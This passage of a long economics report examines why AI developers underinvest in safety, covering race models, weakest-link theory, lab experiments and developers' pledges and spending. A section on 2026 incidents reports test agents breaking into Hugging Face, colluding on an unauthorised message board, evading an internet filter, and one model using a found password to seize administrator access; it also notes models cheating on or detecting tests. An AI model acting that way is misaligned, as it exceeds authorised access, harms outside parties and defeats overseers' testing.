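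The 69-month figure needs equal caution. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and takeoff ends when it does only because total computing power grows almost 3,000-fold. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, its best result would be 30 months and a 47 per cent risk. The common rule also serves the developers, not the public. It leaves out the harm to outsiders, which would justify going slower, and the benefits of AI to consumers, which would justify going faster.

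### Open publication, one firm's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan finds that the race would slow without a rule on speed if every developer published its capability findings immediately, so that they all worked from the same frontier. None could then win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance every developer's models, which would increase the danger to its own business, so it would have to count all the danger it added. In the model, research falls to the same 0.06 per cent as under the common rule.

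Actual open-source releases fall well short of this. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start, and companies keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic companies publish.

Restraint by one developer does much less than the common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three developers makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's business without it, and speed up if it's worth less.

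On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. He adds that even a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, since each signatory would gain by breaking it.

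The accord might still reduce danger by making developers do more safety research. If all three spent 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they would also race harder, putting all the rest into capability, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan contrasts this with the 4 per cent risk that a common rule would achieve at the same level of safety research, but the fall to 54 per cent is a bigger improvement than one developer gets by almost stopping. The developers in his model earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so they lose nothing by cutting them off. Companies that need revenue would be slower to do this, and might offset less of the gain in safety.

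His view of voluntary pledges also depends on the simplifying assumption that each developer picks one research share for the entire takeoff and can't react if another developer cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and in the middle range of danger this is enough to sustain restraint without a law. But the firms would need to see each other's progress, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

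### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Protection can depend on the efforts of several parties in different ways. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. Two of these are the weakest link and total effort, which Anderson and Moore illustrated with programmers and testers. In the third, the best shot, only the greatest single effort counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

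Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost from safety provides all the effort, and the others free-ride. That party does too little because it considers only its own benefit. The same is true under best shot. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from doing more than the party that does the least.

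Adding parties whose costs differ therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may find safety cheap, and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may find it expensive. But if the parties are identical, a weakest-link system need not suffer from underinvestment. Each party knows that its own neglect would make the whole system fail, and that the others will match its effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, accordingly expected free riding to be least common in weakest-link systems and most common in best-shot systems.

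Varian also shows that the right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Under total effort, the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost should be liable for everyone's losses. Full compensation leaves the others with no reason to take care, which is harmless because they shouldn't be doing the work. It would be harmful in a weakest-link system, where one careless party is enough to cause a failure. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule for that case, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that falls below it pays.

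Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal added in 2003 that one party's carelessness can make another's precautions a bad investment, a problem they called interdependent security. Their best-known example is an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but accepts unscreened bags from other airlines.

The same could happen to a developer that would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe and can spend $7 billion to remove its own 10 per cent chance of causing one. If its rivals are safe, the precaution saves it $10 billion in expectation and is worth buying. If its rivals together have a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe anyway, the precaution saves only $5 billion, less than its price. Both carelessness and care can therefore spread through an industry, because each firm's safety affects how worthwhile precautions are for the rest. When the rivals' risk is only a few per cent,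 however, the effect almost disappears.

### Which structure fits AI

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. If one of the five is careless and has a 10 per cent chance, the total is 13.5 per cent. If the other four halve their risks, perhaps at great expense, the total falls only to 11.8 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk instead would lower it to 8.7 per cent.

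This is milder than a true weakest link, in which extra care by the other four would achieve nothing. The milder version is a reasonable model of accidents, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Deliberate misuse is closer to a true weakest link, because an attacker, such as someone who wants help with a biological weapon, can try every model and use the one with the poorest safeguards. Releasing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is similar, since other developers can't take back the copies.

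The weakest-link analogy is imperfect. A careless developer with a weak model may be harmless, so the weakest link is the least careful developer among those whose models could do serious damage. Other developers can also limit some harms after a release, for example by using their own models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

For release and escape, the natural remedy is a minimum standard for every capable developer, with cheap safety tools for those that would struggle to meet it. Rewarding the most careful company for further improvements would do little. A national standard would also fall short, because it wouldn't cover developers in other countries. Countries face their own version of the race, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the pressure is especially strong if they think others aren't adopting comparable safety measures.

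Safety research works differently, because its published results also benefit rivals. If a single method could solve a problem, research on it would be a best-shot problem, and five separate attempts might waste most of the money. If progress comes from many small findings, research is closer to a total-effort problem. Either way, developers will tend to wait for each other to do the research, and a minimum standard of care won't prevent this. Public funding or a jointly financed laboratory would address it more directly.

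Better research doesn't remove the other problems, though. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing developers go faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement. Every capable developer also has to adopt the results, so the weakest-link problem remains. If a new method halves the risk of any developer that uses it, but the careless developer in the example ignores it, the total risk is still 11.8 per cent.

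## Controlled experiments on racing, weakest links and auditors

The race and weakest-link models predict what developers would do if each correctly worked out what was best for itself. Experimenters have tested whether people behave this way in studies of online volunteers, students and, in the most realistic case, working auditors and the factories they inspect.

### An AI race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe also earned more points that round, getting 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing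 Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner, or each player in a tie, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their round earnings no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

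Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the Unsafe share was about 56 per cent at both levels of risk, and the choice of gamble did not predict how people played.

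The rules of the game may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe in just one round, that player would win outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the chance of a setback would be only 10 per cent, so the player could expect about 99 points. The danger became serious only if both players kept choosing Unsafe, when each could expect about 7 points with a maximum risk of 90 per cent and 27 with a maximum of 60 per cent.

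With a maximum of 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who were always careful. The researchers added this group after the first results failed to match their model. Its Unsafe share was 64 per cent. But South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum, and the groups played on different dates. In the regressions, which control for nationality, age and sex, the difference in Unsafe share between the two groups isn't statistically significant.

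After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival had. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent for a player who had just chosen Safe. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only if the regression included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

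Exploratory results deserve less weight than preregistered ones, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by luck. Twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The response to a rival's move is probably not a fluke, since it is strong in all the main regressions that include it. In the preregistered type of analysis, though, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). It also may not be causal, because a rival's last move partly reflects what the player did earlier. An experiment in which a computer made the rival's moves at random could settle whether it is.

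A bigger limitation for studying underinvestment is that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, not rivals or bystanders. The game shows that people will gamble with their own winnings to get ahead, but not how much harm to others they would accept.

### Language models in the same race

Language models are a cheap substitute for human participants if they behave like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same race against copies of themselves. They recorded 60 sequences of play for each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

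The human participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its pattern of play was different. Grouping all the sequences by similarity revealed eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in human play. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of these patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

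Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This is sensible for a player facing an exact copy of itself, because mutual Unsafe play yields 61 points at the lowest risk and 7 at the highest. People's choices depended much more on their rival's previous choice.

The models were also very easy to steer. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to play. An experimenter who used models in place of people could therefore get nearly any level of recklessness by rewording one sentence in the prompt.

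It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Their main test of understanding covered only this model, not the seven they compared with people. They also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these figures can't show whether having more players makes a race more dangerous.

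### Why large groups settle for little effort

The standard laboratory test of a weakest link comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

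As in Varian's theory of identical parties, nobody gains by free-riding on a group that is working hard. A student who drops from 7 to 6 while the others stay at 7 loses 10 cents. The students could all see that full effort was the best outcome.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that students' efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students had reached the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group. Effort didn't fall like this when students played in pairs. Crawford observes that most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in a small group but not in a large one.

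Simple arithmetic shows why they might be right. Suppose every other player will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others will choose 7 is above 50 per cent. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of one partner. In a group of five, a player must be about 84 per cent sure of each of the others, and in a group of fifteen, about 95 per cent. A dozen developers with similar payoffs would need to be about 94 per cent sure of each other. They could all want high standards and still cut corners because they doubted that everyone else would keep to those standards.

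Making effort free solved the problem only while it stayed free. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the 10-cent charge, 84 per cent of the students chose the highest effort at once, and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. When the charge was brought back, 84 per cent were at the lowest effort within five rounds. The students had just seen nearly everyone make the effort when it cost nothing, but this didn't convince them that others would pay for it.

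Later experimenters had more success in getting groups to coordinate. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper reported in 2006 that groups of four stuck at low effort improved when the reward for coordinating was raised, and kept most of the improvement when it was lowered again. A small increase worked as well as a large one. In the same year, Roberto Weber found that some groups could sustain high effort if they started as pairs and grew slowly to twelve, with newcomers seeing how earlier members had played. Groups that started with twelve people did badly. For AI, this favours getting a few leading developers to comply with a standard before extending it to others, as long as the newcomers can see that the first group complied.

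### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

Checking whether others comply usually means relying on an auditor, and auditors have incentives of their own. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a study of these audits, the plants that reported a price paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge so little because they often didn't take all the measurements.

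Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
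- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

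To find out how bad the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

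Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some cheating continued, though. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 39 per cent were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

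The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, these penalties included cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

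The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements would still have a reason to invent them.

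### From participants to company boards

Experimenters can isolate a mechanism by fixing the rules and changing one thing at a time, which is almost impossible to do with a real company. This doesn't tell them how strong the mechanism would be among AI developers. An online participant decides alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2, while a company's board may deliberate for months over billions of dollars, with lawyers and investors watching. The board also knows who its rivals are and can talk to them in public, which the players in the race and weakest-link games couldn't do. A board might therefore find restraint easier than those players did, although its prize for winning is far larger.

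The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to how companies behave, because its participants were real businesses that faced costs and penalties. A developer that chooses and pays its own safety auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and a public body could assign and pay the auditor instead. Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their reading with the auditor's. No instrument measures the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so two honest auditors might disagree, and a regulator couldn't easily tell an honest mistake from a favour to the client. The plants also had good reason to fear an accurate report because their regulator could punish them, whereas a developer whose regulator had no such power could ignore a damning audit.

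## What frontier developers have spent, promised and done

The developers' own accounts, promises and conduct involve the real stakes, which an experiment does not, but the companies control most of what outsiders learn about them.

### The published figures

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Investors can sue if the filing misleads them. Reuters, in *Anthropic's IPO filings*, reported from an earlier draft that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. In the first half of 2026 alone it spent $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

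Published breakdowns don't show how much of this was spent on safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sorts the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff and everything else. Safety work could fall under any of the four. Developers publish system cards, which describe the safety tests on a new model but generally not what the tests cost.

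In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a headcount of about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the latest transfers were about 2 per cent of the company. The total share of staff working on safety and security could be much larger.

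In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to this. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company added computing power. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been only about 5 per cent of what it used over the four years.

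The S-1 does help answer the earlier question of whether Anthropic could pay for a large accident. In mid-2025, Trout was unsure whether the company could raise $20 billion. By June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it would now meet that threshold. But it had also signed agreements, some of them conditional, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres. It remains judgment-proof against the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

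### Why a share of spending proves little

Developers have no agreed definition of safety spending. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both less likely to give dangerous advice and a better product. Protecting a model's weights keeps them from both criminals and competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An accountant could reasonably classify that work as safety, ordinary maintenance or the protection of trade secrets. Delaying a release may be the most expensive precaution, but most of its cost is lost revenue, which doesn't appear in the accounts as spending.

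Even an exact figure for a developer's safety spending wouldn't be enough to tell whether it was too low, because the right amount depends on how much protection each dollar buys. In the invented example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the best amount for society to spend equals about 10 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses. That share would fall to about 3.5 per cent if each dollar bought ten times as much protection, and rise to 27 per cent if it bought a tenth as much. A developer that spent 5 per cent might be spending too much or far too little.

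Published research is easier to count than spending. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised him. But readers pointed out that he had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). They also objected that developers keep most of their work on improving language models secret. Because the total leaves out that work, the safety share is a poor measure of how researchers divide their time.

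The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do, not what they spend. Seven experts assessed nine developers on evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

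The reviewers applied their own standards, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so a poor grade may partly reflect secrecy. The spread of grades is still informative. If the least careful capable developer largely determines the risk, as in the weakest-link models, Anthropic's C+ is less reassuring than it would be if every developer had earned one.

### Less time for outside testers

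*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that some outside testers were getting far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, linked these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, and said that testers who want to keep their access "have to stay on their good side".

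Axios didn't give figures for each developer, and testers have an interest in asking for more access. The testers said that good tests now need more computing power and that models increasingly cheat or recognise that someone is testing them. This suggests that more efficient testing hasn't made up for the shorter tests.

The cap on use is perhaps the most revealing complaint, because raising it would use some of a developer's computing power while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Models of a single developer predict that it will spend too little in such cases.

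Longer tests before release might still come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a model with the wrong goals can already do harm during training or internal tests.

### Promises that developers weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

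The new condition implies that stopping alone would achieve little if a close rival carried on. Amodei has since made similar arguments. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei also says that one careless company could endanger the public even if most developers followed safety standards.

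The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

A company has little reason to withdraw a pledge that it expects will never constrain it, so the change suggests that Anthropic saw a real chance of having to stop, though it may also have wanted to avoid accusations of breaking its word. How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when it mattered, which nobody can now know.

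Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a slowdown or pause under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify. None of the proposals defines what would trigger or end a pause. Such conditions would make sense for a developer in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, which would prefer restraint but can't achieve it alone. They would also make sense for a developer that never wanted to stop and expected them not to be met, so the statements alone don't show which kind of developer is making them.

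More specific promises are easier to check. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI said it would match this. Mowshowitz reports that both are letting evaluators in but giving them less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to an outsider came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

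METR published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

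Hugging Face was affected first, when it had to deal with a break-in that came from another company's test. OpenAI's losses came later and were mostly delays. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI had stopped any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that didn't meet stricter controls.

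The stricter controls didn't prevent every escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

Anthropic had similar failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable web access. One early model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system, which gave it access to someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected,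 suspended some of its cyber-security tests and paused its riskier training environments.

An accident doesn't prove that a company spent too little, because even the best level of spending leaves some risk. Better evidence would be a cheap precaution that nobody took. Checking that a test environment is offline looks like one, and its cost would have been trivial for a company spending almost $1.5 billion a month on computing. But precautions are easier to identify after an accident than before it. They may also become less effective as models improve. Chan doubts that anyone can easily build a secure box for a system much smarter than its builders.

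### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers have also given up time and money for safety, sometimes before anything went wrong outside the company. In September 2026 Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called the delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

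Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, raises some good objections. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to start. Its S-1 had already listed what appears to be the same delay as a risk to investors before Amodei presented it as an example of responsibility. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and two more models in November.

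The S-1 makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors could bring lawsuits. Anthropic also warns in it that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors. Such warnings are weak evidence of how large the cost will be, since companies list even remote risks to protect themselves, and Anthropic's risk warnings fill about 94 pages. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors minded the delay.

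In the same essay, Amodei called for legislation, which could slow Anthropic's rivals or keep out newcomers. His proposals would restrain competitors, for example by making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. But he also wants regulators to be able to block Anthropic's own training and releases, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules. A company that wanted only legal protection would be unlikely to ask for that. Amodei may sincerely support these rules and also expect Anthropic to benefit from them.

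The pauses show that racing developers sometimes slow down. This is consistent with the claim that they slow down less than they should because they count only their own losses.

### The case that markets already reward safety

If customers, investors and staff reward careful developers, the shortfall in safety investment may be smaller than economic models predict. Amodei has argued that companies want AI models they can easily control and understand, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's sales are at least consistent with this. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over a year.

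But these customers may have chosen Anthropic because its models were good at their work. The company's growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, just after it had received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals' models being more useful at the time. One quarter isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a reputation for safety didn't make up for a weaker product.

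The reward also depends on the buyer. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, distinguishes four sources of revenue: businesses, governments, consumers and a developer's own use of its models. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious. Consumers often can't judge a model's safety, and some of the harm falls on other people. When a developer uses a model internally, there is no customer to ask for safeguards. Internal use matters more as developers rely on AI to do their research. Anthropic warned investors that AI-assisted research might improve its models' capabilities faster than the company could develop the corresponding safety measures.

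Trout similarly distinguishes product accidents, which harm the buyer, from accidents that harm outsiders. Market pressure reinforces the law in preventing the first kind but does much less to prevent catastrophes of the second kind. For example, a business that paid OpenAI for reliable answers from its models wasn't also paying for Hugging Face's security.

Staff may reward companies for safety even when customers don't. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterwards. This could be a real incentive, because researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. However, the evidence is his own account, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

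The attack on Hugging Face has probably increased the commercial value of safety. Developers now know that an escaped agent can stop their training for weeks and attract unwelcome attention from customers and governments. In the invented example, a developer that raised its estimate of its own loss from $20 billion to $50 billion would roughly double its safety spending, but would still spend only about a sixth of what would be best for society. An incident would also damage competitors' reputations, and the developer has no reason to count that harm. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which hurt the whole nuclear industry.

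### Conduct without a comparison

OpenAI paused after the attack on Hugging Face, but its conduct doesn't show why. It might have feared lawsuits, new laws, the loss of customers or a worse accident, or its executives might have thought pausing was right. The best remedy depends on the reason. If OpenAI paused to keep customers, better public information about safety might produce more such decisions. If it feared lawsuits, stronger liability would be a better choice. If its executives acted on conviction, their successors might behave differently under the same rules.

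Comparing Anthropic's grade with xAI's can't isolate the effect of any one incentive, because the two companies differ in their founders, finances, customers and models. Incident counts can't isolate it either, because they include only incidents that someone discovered and disclosed. A developer that watches its agents closely and publishes its mistakes may look more dangerous than one that does neither.

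To estimate the effect of an incentive, researchers need to know what similar companies would have done without it. They could learn this if a new rule applied to some developers before others, or only to those above a certain size. But there are so few frontier developers, and they watch each other so closely, that a rule for one might still change how the others behaved.

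## Certificates and audits as evidence of safety

Customers can reward a careful developer only if they can tell it apart from a careless one. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars, which sellers know far more about than buyers do.

### When the safe seller leaves

Suppose, with invented prices, that half of all products are safe. Buyers would pay $100 for a safe product and $40 for an unsafe one, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $70. An unsafe product costs $30 to make, so its seller makes a profit. A safe one costs $80, so its seller would lose $10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, they cut their offer to $40. Nobody makes the safe product any more, although it was worth $20 more to buyers than it cost to make.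 Its seller would have stayed if it had cost less than $70 to make, or if more than two-thirds of all products had been safe.

In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Cars vary evenly in quality from worthless to excellent, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The cars would sell if neither side could judge quality.

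Buyers can see how capable an AI model is and will pay for that, but they can't see most of its safety quality, so a developer earns little by improving safety.

A certificate could solve the problem in the first example if it persuaded buyers to pay $100. The safe seller could afford to pay up to $20 for it. But the unsafe seller would pay up to $60, because its profit would rise from $10 to $70. The unsafe seller would therefore buy the certificate at any flat fee the safe seller could afford. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973, using the example of education, that a signal works only if it costs more for those who lack the quality it is supposed to reveal.

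A test can deter unsafe sellers by failing their products. If the test costs $15 and safe products always pass, unsafe sellers will stay away only if their chance of passing is below 25 per cent. A guarantee, one of Akerlof's remedies, also costs more for a seller whose products often fail. Guarantees would do little about catastrophic risk, though, because a developer can't credibly promise to pay for more damage than it can afford.

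### The TRUSTe seal

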